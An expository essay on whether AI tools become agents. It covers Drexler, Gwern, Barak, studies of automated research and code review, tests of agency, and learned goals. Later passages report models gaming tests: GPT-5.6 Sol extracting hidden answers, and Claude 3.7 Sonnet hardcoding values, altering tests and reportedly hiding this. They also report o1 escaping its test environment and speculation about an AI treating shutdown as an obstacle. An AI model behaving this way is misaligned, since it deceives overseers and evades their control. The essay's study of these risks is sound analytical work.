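In Alexander's account, Drexler worries more about what people will do with services. Criminals and hostile armies could use them, and companies could design an endlessly addictive social network. Alexander connects this with the AI researcher Paul Christiano's concern that AI services will be better at goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving users something of real value. If so, services might strengthen some of society's worst tendencies more than they help ordinary people. All of these harms could happen without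 an agent, and Drexler's model does little to prevent them.

The plan for containing rogue agents depends on a period in which the defenders have powerful services and nobody yet has a powerful agent. But if one can make an agent by connecting a planner, an executor and the internet, powerful services and powerful agents should arrive at nearly the same time. Drexler argued that a general agent would require conceptual breakthroughs that services don't. That was a reasonable view in 2019, but developers have since turned language models into agents by putting them in harnesses and training them to work there. By 2023 Drexler thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably develop them. He still saw no compelling value in them, given what services could do.

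An agent could, however, make money for its owner. Suppose someone tells an agent to earn as much as it legally can and then leaves it alone. Services could do each productive task, from designing a product to keeping the accounts, but the owner would have to find the opportunities, decide which services to buy and notice when a plan had failed. An agent would do these things too. Drexler's argument concerns what society as a whole can get from AI. Even if he is right that agents add nothing to that, they could still be very valuable to their owners.

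The owner could instead buy a strategy service and approve its proposals. Ngo considered such a case, in which a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI recommends or the way another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep her. Its separate systems gradually merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this scenario was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other ways AI might go wrong.

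Keeping a human chief executive might not make a company much less efficient, because the machines would do most of the thinking. She could follow their advice as a driver follows a route finder, checking only that the road isn't closed. But her job would then resemble that of a board of directors, which doesn't run the company, though it can dismiss the person who does.

The delay from checking may be small in many cases but still matter in some. Peter McCluskey, another early reviewer quoted on Overcoming Bias, considered the task of curing cancer. In Drexler's approach, with AI's help, people would break the task into narrower goals and reject any they couldn't evaluate. McCluskey thought this might delay a cure by hours to months compared with using a general agent. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but this one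 came close enough to unsettle him.

Scott Alexander raises three further doubts on Slate Star Codex. First, some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have too few past examples to learn from, and people manage them with common sense drawn from many subjects. Drexler accepts that such tasks may need a system with broad knowledge, but says that system can still be a service. Second, Alexander asks whether training in simulated worlds might produce agents more easily than services, perhaps without the designers noticing. Third, he wonders whether thinking can stay separate from agency forever. People constantly choose what to look at, which books to read and whose advice to take, and a machine that makes such choices may eventually outperform one that doesn't.

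Alexander admits he doesn't understand why Drexler expects no pressure to build agents if agents would be more effective. Gwern's essay describes this pressure.

Even if services come first, Ngo thinks researchers should mostly work on agents, though he holds this view less confidently than his others. He argues that a large risk is easier to reduce by a given amount than a small one. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, which is more than the 4.5 removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths. These figures are illustrative, and the argument depends on agents being much more dangerous than services. It also treats the two kinds of work as separate. If Drexler is right that services will be the main means of controlling agents, making services safe and reliable would reduce both risks.

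### Automated research in 2026

Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute predicted that AI would speed up its own development through many separate systems rather than through one self-improving agent. Alexander's review describes a stronger version of this prediction, in which human researchers still have to apply the results, and automating every part of the work would be a "weird idiosyncratic project". The stronger version has turned out to be wrong about what companies want. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the automation of AI research as an explicit premise of the leading AI companies.

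The highest figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries the work forward under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also made this assessment itself, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues mention an earlier claim of the same kind, that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. They note that the claim doesn't appear in the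 model's 81-page system card, the document in which OpenAI describes its testing.

Kirgis and colleagues wanted an outside test of research that no program can score, using a method called a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it can handle. An agent had to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

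Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments, its own computer and full web access. It could give work to subagents, one of which acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues in advance, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, so in this respect the agents did better than expected.

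The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents had started with sensible ideas, close to the graders' own first approaches, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work, which its grader called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their credit for running the model unspent.

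The referee is the most interesting part for Drexler's model because it is a small version of his arrangement of proposers and critics. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones, and the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. A good critic evidently doesn't help much if the proposer can't tell which criticisms matter. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that we can't be sure the critic was good, since both papers deserved rejection and a referee that rejects everything would have looked the same.

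The experiment covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, so they have a public position on how fast AI will change things. But the faults were not subtle, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a further run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's own harness. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

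These results don't necessarily contradict the companies' figures. Much AI research consists of improving a number that a program can check, such as how fast a small model trains, and agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on such tasks and how much on open-ended research. If most of it depends on such tasks, agents could speed up AI development a great deal even if they still can't write a decent conference paper.

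Drexler was right that research would divide into tasks and that machines would take over some of them long before others. He also seems right, so far, that AI improves AI through an ordinary development process, in which people set the priorities and one model helps to build the next. The systems that do the work fit his services model less well, because they are general models that run as agents for hours or days, choose their own experiments and delegate to copies of themselves. They look more like Ngo's overseer than like a translation service, but they lack what Ngo thought an overseer would need most, an understanding broad enough to see how the parts of a project affect one another. For now people supply that judgement. When Kirgis and colleagues left it to the agents, one of them had settled on its method by the end of the first afternoon.

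## Why useful tools get turned into agents

Expert graders rejected both papers that the agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues, yet companies keep giving such systems more work to do alone. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, offers two reasons to expect this. First, a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. Second, a system that chooses its own data, computation and experiments as it learns becomes more capable than one that only processes what people give it.

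The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for pressure from builders and users. People who look up directions, for example, want to get to their destination without having to drive. Armstrong argued that a planner might rank becoming an agent as the best plan, but Gwern's two arguments don't depend on what any plan contains. They support a prediction about what people will build, so agents could replace tools even if Karnofsky is right that tools are safer.

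### The price of approving every step

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing about how much a whole process gains when part of it gets faster. Suppose a person's step takes up a fraction $s$ of the total time, and engineers make everything else $k$ times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/k}$$

If a human accounts for a fraction $s$ of the time a task takes, faster software can't speed up the whole task by more than a factor of $1/s$. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the speed. As the software improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so the gain from removing the person grows. Eventually it may be worth using a replacement that is worse at the job but much faster.

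Suppose an office agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends two minutes checking each one. The review takes over 33 hours, more than four people can do in a working day, and costs £1,000 at £30 an hour. If the agent needs five seconds per action, its own work takes only 83 minutes, so a rival that skips approval finishes about 25 times sooner than a firm with a single reviewer. The firm could also cut its review to 83 minutes by having the reviewer spend five seconds on each action, but nobody can check much in that time.

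Gwern adds that the person may contribute little for the money. People who oversee software tend to lose the skill they would need to correct it, as drivers do when they always follow a satnav. But removing people is also risky. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when its software malfunctioned. Gwern isn't surprised, because no profitable firm in that business could have many people in the loop, which makes it hard for people to step in quickly when something goes wrong. He accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks "the pressure will always be there".

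The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it depends on someone approving the actions one at a time. A manager could instead spend 20 minutes reviewing the agent's plan for the day and two minutes checking each of ten risky actions, which would take 40 minutes in total. Competition therefore makes it very hard for a firm to keep approving every step, but puts much less pressure on it to give up control over plans.

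### What a system gains by choosing

The learning argument would hold even if approval took no time or effort. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a glue fails, and each test shows only whether the glue holds at one temperature. If the laboratory fixes all its tests in advance, it needs about 1,000. If it chooses each temperature after seeing the last result, it can start at 500, then test 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, which takes about ten tests. In general, choosing tests this way reduces the number needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ (as a fraction of the range) from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Gwern cites this kind of result from research on active learning, in which a model selects the examples it would learn most from.

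He finds similar choices at every level of a modern AI system. Inside a network, attention mechanisms focus computation on the most relevant parts of the input, and some designs compute for longer on harder questions. During training, software can select the most useful examples or search for a better network design.

Some knowledge also comes only from acting. A robot arm moving at random will almost never grip an object, so even a huge recording of its movements teaches a network very little about gripping. A robot that tries its best guess, sees the result and tries again can make progress. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves and became superhuman only after it played against itself, which took it into positions the human games didn't contain. Records of expert behaviour similarly show little about how to recover from the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them.

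Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it is a tool. So it can do at least as well as any tool, and better when actions help. He adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting. That condition matters a lot because developers have a limited computing budget, and using more of it to teach a system to act leaves less for teaching it to predict.

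Many of Gwern's examples also aren't agents in any sense that matters for safety. For example, every current language model uses attention, including one that only translates sentences. A developer could let a system choose its own training examples in a laboratory and then release a tool that just answers questions. The argument does show that choice helps a system learn, and that for skills such as gripping or winning at Go, the choices have to include actions with consequences. This gives developers a reason to train systems as agents, but the reason to let the finished system act without asking has to come from the economic argument.

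### The intelligence forklift

*GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, describes a different division of labour, in which a model supplies intelligence to whoever uses it. Barak is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can walk 24 metres carrying a 300 kg yoke in under 20 seconds, but with a forklift he is stronger than she is. He suggests treating both strength and intelligence as properties of the whole system. In his account, a model trained to continue text is a general problem-solver without goals.

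The user may be a person or an AI agent that developers make from the same model by further training or just a prompt. Barak doesn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, and he doesn't insist on a human in the loop. He disagrees with Gwern about where the capability comes from. He thinks prediction on fixed data is the most efficient way to turn computing into intelligence, so he expects large static models to provide most of the capability, with agents as a thin layer on top. He put the predictor's share of GPT-3.5's training computation at 99.9%. He also thinks that if many agents with different aims can use the same model, a world of competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single agent, though not necessarily safer.

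For several years, developments fit Barak's view. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) that developers made progress from 2018 to 2023 mainly by scaling up next-word prediction. OpenAI used about a million times more of this training for GPT-4 than for GPT-1. Gwern had not ruled out such progress. He calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", and he was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents though its developers had trained it only to predict text.

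Developers then began training these predictors further with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, describe the practice environments for this training as central to how leading companies now work. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year.

Readers can check how much training has been added to a base model, at least when its makers publish the figures. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the computing used to build Olmo 3, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model comes in an "Instruct" version, which follows instructions, and a "Think" version, which reasons at length before it answers. Both start from the same base model, which took about 1.12 million GPU hours (one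 GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour).

| Version of the 32-billion-parameter model | GPU hours after the shared base | Share of that version's total |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 7,128 | 0.6% |
| Think | 96,561 | 7.9% |

The Instruct version is fairly close to Barak's estimate, but the Think version is far from it. Most of the extra energy went into generating attempts at problems so that reinforcement learning could reward the good ones. These figures cover only the final training runs. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs used over 90% of the computing for reinforcement learning, compared with 68.5% for the original prediction training. The added layer's share of the whole effort is therefore larger than the table shows.

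The share of computing used for reinforcement learning may also grow with model size. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Commercial models are much larger, so extrapolating the trend to them is unreliable.

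However, a layer's share of the computing doesn't measure how much capability it adds. Ord considers reinforcement learning very inefficient, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that more of it lets a model do tasks it couldn't do before, no matter how much computing the user allowed it. If that is right, a layer that uses 8% of the computing may determine whether the system can do a given job.

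Barak was right that prediction came first and still supplies most of these models' knowledge, though developers did go on to train them to act, as Gwern said they would. The expectation that tools and agents would specialise has proved less accurate, because companies now sell one model that both answers questions in a chat window and runs commands in a harness. If the training to act is only a thin layer on top of prediction, Gwern's economic argument is stronger, because turning a predictor into an agent then costs little.

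### Spreadsheets that stayed spreadsheets

One critic of Gwern's essay objected that most software is passive and has stayed that way. A spreadsheet does nothing until somebody types in it. No spreadsheet that pursues goals has driven it out of the market, and hardly anyone has asked for one.

The critic separates several meanings of "agent". It can mean something that acts without prompting, something that acts on another's behalf, something with goals of its own, or something with free will or consciousness. Automated trading software is an agent in the first two senses, because it trades unprompted and for its owner. But the owner doesn't want it to have goals of its own, since it might then lose money, break the law or make money for someone else. So the market doesn't always reward more agency.

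This is a fair correction to the slogan, but both of Gwern's arguments still hold. Amdahl's law gives a firm a reason to want software that acts unprompted on the firm's behalf, but no reason to want software with private aims. Whether training could produce such aims without anyone wanting them is a separate question. The spreadsheet recalculates in a fraction of a second, and the slow part is the person gathering the figures and typing them in, so the pressure to automate falls more on the user's work than on the tool. An agent can now do that work, while the spreadsheet it fills in stays passive.

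### When review becomes the slowest step

Software firms are the best place to test the economic argument because they adopted agents early and keep detailed records. Programmers usually submit changes as a "pull request", a set of proposed edits that a colleague, acting as the human in the loop, reviews before it joins the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests each completed, using AI. Ten months later, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many as before. Some of that rise would have happened anyway. In their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers attribute a factor of 1.46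 to AI.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to check. The company responded mostly by automating the review too:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
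| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

This is very close to what Gwern's argument predicts. AI made the writing faster, and review became the slowest step. The company then moved much of the review to machines, without anyone having to decide in advance that people should check less.

It is harder to tell whether the company lost anything by it. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that works now but is hard to maintain. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools. Even there, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in newer code but by only 12% in code begun before 2022, and the 12% increase could be due to chance.

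Studies of other developers show similar strain. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI reviewers helped with quality and speed, but those who used them had no less difficulty keeping up.

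### Much more code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the extra work reaches users. It studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. It compares three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; "sync" agents, which write and edit code while the developer works alongside; and "async" agents, which take a task and work on it alone.

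Each step towards agency produced more code. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%, adding synchronous agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding asynchronous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects that a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of finished releases by only 30%. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps didn't.

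Eastwood's article for MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that async agents can't release software directly, so the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for them. The 30% figure therefore excludes the most autonomous tools and can't show what would happen if firms let them publish.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which AI output and human effort combine at each stage of production. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

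$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 X^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the work that AI does and $H$ is human effort. If both start at 1, output is 1. Now let $X$ grow without limit while $H$ stays the same. The first term vanishes, and output rises only to $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.26. Unlimited code would raise output by 26%, because people still have to review, test and release it.

This could be a reason to expect agents to matter less than their makers hope. It also indicates how much a firm would gain by taking people out of the later stages, which supports Gwern's account of the incentive. But the app stores suggest a limit that his argument leaves out. Removing the reviewer won't help if the slowest step is finding customers who want another app.

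### From approving steps to interrupting them

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they switch from approving actions to monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would give them more reason to interrupt.

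When people are asked to approve single steps, they nearly always say yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%. This doesn't prove that anyone was careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. An experiment gives better evidence of carelessness. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had answered 50 or more requests.

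The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check that lets the agent work longer. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still misses 11%. Anthropic made the check the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other apps.

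People were far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presented for approval. This supports the less time-consuming arrangement for the office agent, in which a manager reads the plan and leaves most of the steps alone. Plans are also the kind of output Karnofsky wanted his planner to show people. Reviewing plans has therefore proved the most useful part of tool AI in practice, while users and companies are giving up direct human control over every action.

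Outside programming, the change has been slow. In Anthropic's study, software work made up nearly half of the actions agents took through its service for developers, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, although METR had measured much longer time horizons on its tests. The study ended in early 2026, covered only Anthropic's customers and relied on Claude to classify what they were doing, so the current figures may be quite different. Large firms have also been more cautious than individuals. When the automated check became the default for everyone else, their administrators still had to switch it on.

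In the same study, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the office agent would take eight irreversible actions among its 1,000 a day, and a person could check them properly in 16 minutes. But a person or program would first have to pick the eight out of the thousand.

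## When a trained system counts as an agent

Companies sell these systems as agents, but people disagree about whether the word is accurate. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on *The Daily Show* that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025) cites this remark as an example of a mistaken view that is becoming dominant. She argues that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, and that no machine can currently do this. Her list is close to one by the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used self-reactiveness to mean regulating one's own conduct while carrying out a plan, and self-reflectiveness to mean examining one's own thoughts and motives.

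Harari and Margaryan could agree about everything an AI system does and still disagree about whether to call it a tool or an agent. A model that finds a new method of proof has invented something, which supports Harari, but Margaryan can reply that it never considered whether the problem was worth solving. She also prefers "tool" because she thinks the way people talk about AI affects how they design and regulate it, and she wants them to keep control of it. That may be a good reason to use the word, but it isn't evidence about what the systems do.

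David Holtgrave, in *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), thinks people see agency in machines they don't know how to use. In his main example, a painter buys a robot that paints on command. At first the pictures come out wrong, but the painter gradually learns how to word the commands and what to expect. Visitors to the gallery complain that a robot made the painting. Holtgrave thinks they would change their minds if they knew what the painter knows, and would blame the painter for any flaw. Similarly, if you burn your hair trying to dry it with a toaster, the toaster's agency is a bad explanation for the burn. Unpredictable results don't show there is a second agent either, since people throw dice to get a result they don't control.

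This is convincing about the painter, who inspects every picture, but less so about systems that work alone for hours. METR's staff have a lot of practice with such systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol still extracted hidden answers from their tests. With more practice, a user might come to expect this by learning that the model tends to make tests pass by whatever means it finds. The user would then know the model's goal, or something very like one, so knowing a system well can be a reason to call it an agent. Holtgrave accepts that a building worker can be both a tool and an agent, and that the foreman's ignorance of how to use him wouldn't explain why a building fell down. He doesn't accept the same about machines, because he expects that with practice users could get what they intend from them.

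### Three tests for agency

These writers use different tests, so it helps to state the tests exactly:

- **Margaryan's test:** does the system act with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity?
- **Dennett's test:** is treating the system as a rational agent, with beliefs and desires, the most efficient way to predict its behaviour successfully?
- **The adaptation test:** would the system follow a different policy if its actions affected the world in a different way?

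Margaryan doesn't say how to check whether a machine has her four features. A coding agent shows outward signs of all four, since it writes a plan, compares the results with the plan and sometimes criticises its own approach. It qualifies if those signs are enough, but if the features require something like a person's inner life, no behaviour could show whether it has them. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, sets a stricter condition by requiring a truly autonomous system to maintain and reproduce itself as an organism does, which no present AI system is close to doing.

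*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett as saying that some computers "undeniably are" intentional systems, whether or not they have thoughts or desires. Chess programs are the standard example. A good player can often predict a strong program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and will find the best move, whereas nobody can do so by following its code by hand. Systems that can be predicted this way are usually called "goal-directed".

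One objection is that passing Dennett's test depends on who is making the prediction. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* describes imaginary Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone, without crediting us with beliefs. By their standards, we might be no more believers than a thermostat is. Dennett replied that the Martians would still miss something objective, the patterns in human behaviour that one can describe only in terms of beliefs and desires. His reply also counts against Holtgrave. An engineer could in principle calculate a model's every output from its weights, the numbers set during training, but the model's behaviour would still show a pattern of passing tests by any available means.

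The adaptation test comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which compares a firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would charge a different price if its customers cared less about price. The rock stops the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose with probability $p$ and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability $q$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

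$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

With $p=0.75$ and $q=0.9$, this is 0.70, while choosing left gives 0.30. If $q$ changes to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would do as well as the real one before the change, but it would still roll right afterward. Anyone who watched only the first arrangement couldn't tell them apart, so the test requires changing the consequences and letting the system find out.

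Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what one includes in the system. Suppose a heater is replaced with a machine that cools the room when the thermostat switches it on. The thermostat would still switch it on when the room is cold, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the finished policy is fixed but training in a different environment would have produced a different one.

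| System | Margaryan's test | Dennett's test | Adaptation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Barely, since its switching rule predicts it just as well | No, unless one includes its designers |
| Route finder | No | Barely, since knowing how it ranks routes is enough | No, unless one includes its developers |
| Chatbot | No | Partly: assuming it is trying to help predicts many of its answers | Sometimes, if the user explains what will follow from an answer |
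| Coding agent | No, according to Margaryan, though it shows the outward signs | Yes, for most of a task | Usually, within a task |

Kenton and colleagues discuss only the thermostat, so the other verdicts in the last column are open to argument. The route finder does not adapt to changes in what its output does. If drivers began taking the opposite of every route it recommended, it would go on recommending the same ones. It does show a different route when there is a traffic jam, which may look like adaptation, but the jam changes the situation, not the effect of the output.

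A coding agent is different even though its weights are also fixed, because the model receives the result of each command. If a command that normally saves a file starts deleting it, a capable agent will detect that the file is missing and try something else. Language models can adapt this way without retraining, but most of the systems Kenton and colleagues had in mind in 2022 could not.

The adaptation test has serious limits. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether it classes something as a decision depends on which variables the researcher puts in the model. Matt MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the test, identify a worse problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). A researcher can draw the same causal model in two equivalent ways, and the test detects an agent in only one of them. They also say that nobody can apply the test in practice. Their own measure,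 which is closer to Dennett's test, scores a system by how well an assumed goal predicts what the system does.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that people stop debating whether AI systems will "be agents" and instead discuss how far it makes sense to treat a given system as one. This is good advice for the thermostat and the coding agent, which differ in degree on two of the three tests. But it doesn't settle where a system's goals come from, which matters more for safety than whether we call the system an agent.

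### Goals that nobody chose

A user gives a coding agent its task, but training may have given the underlying model other goals. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), explain how this could happen. They distinguish what training optimises a system for from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. For example, training optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier generally only labels pictures and doesn't search for ways to make fewer errors.

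Some trained networks might themselves search through possible actions, comparing how well each serves some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training procedure the base optimizer. They use "inner alignment" for the problem of making the network's objective match the one the developers used in training, since the two may differ.

Training can produce a goal that developers did not intend, because it rewards behaviour and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers train a coding agent on 1,000 tasks and reward it whenever the tests pass. On 980 of the tasks, the only practical way to pass is to write a working program, so an agent that aims at working programs and one that aims at passing tests earn the same reward. On the other 20, a flaw in the tests makes cheating easier than writing a working program. The agent that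 aims at passing tests does better on these, so training slightly favours the unintended goal. This can happen even if neither agent has a goal in any rich sense, since a loose collection of habits that lead to passed tests would be enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use this kind of case to answer people who say that AI is just a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, so they can't make a system docile just by wanting it to be. The page gives several examples of systems doing what nobody asked for. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed tests by returning the expected values directly or by altering the tests, and users reported that it hid these shortcuts in other files. OpenAI's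 o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention that chatbots make up answers when told to admit ignorance. This is weak evidence of agency, because faulty tools, such as a car with bad brakes, also do things their users don't want. The cheating is better evidence, because the system reaches a particular result, a passed test, by different methods in different cases, even though the user asked for something else. The reports of hiding are harder to interpret, since code can end up scattered across files for many reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies are trying to build agents because customers and investors want them, which is the economic pressure Gwern describes. They also expect systems to become more driven as training makes them more effective.

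### Long tasks and wanting

Soares had defended that expectation in more detail before the book, posting as So8res (2023). *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that success at long tasks and behaving as if one wants things are more or less the same fact. A long project in the real world meets obstacles that nobody can list in advance. A system that drifts towards a different target after each obstacle won't finish, so one that reliably finishes must keep returning to its target whatever gets in the way. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense and makes no claim about feelings. For example, people might start to think a blender wants to blend apples if it crawled to the pantry and filled itself with them.

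Soares also claims that the target may not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want good food, warmth and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. A system that had the wrong target and was very good at getting around obstacles could treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

The strongest objections to Soares's *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* came from Paul Christiano and other commenters. Christiano argued that a system that is good at identifying the best action for achieving one outcome may be just as good at doing so for another. If so, its user controls what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk require a system whose goals people can't control and that might interfere with their tests. Christiano thinks Soares shifts from the harmless sense of wanting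 to the dangerous one.

Another commenter pointed out that a chess program plans many moves ahead but won't stop you from turning the board over, because it has no goal outside the game. Soares had said himself that a chess program shows a little of this wanting. His argument can still hold if real projects, unlike chess, require a system to deal with whatever happens around it. A long software task is somewhere between the two, since the agent has to cope with missing files and broken tools but seldom with anything further from the task.

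The commenters also argued about whether a person could avoid the problem by asking for one step at a time. Soares thinks nobody can write out a complete plan in advance. If a research project has 12 experiments with three possible results each, a complete plan needs $3^{12}$, or 531,441, branches. So someone has to keep consulting the planner as results come in, and then the planner is steering the project. A critic answered that the planner's goals might still extend only to the next step. If developers trained a system for six-month projects by having people rate each hour of its work, it would learn to do things that look good to a rater after an hour, and might never acquire a six-month goal. This reply seems right about what such training would reward, but developers would have to accept weaker performance wherever the raters misjudged what would help in the long run.

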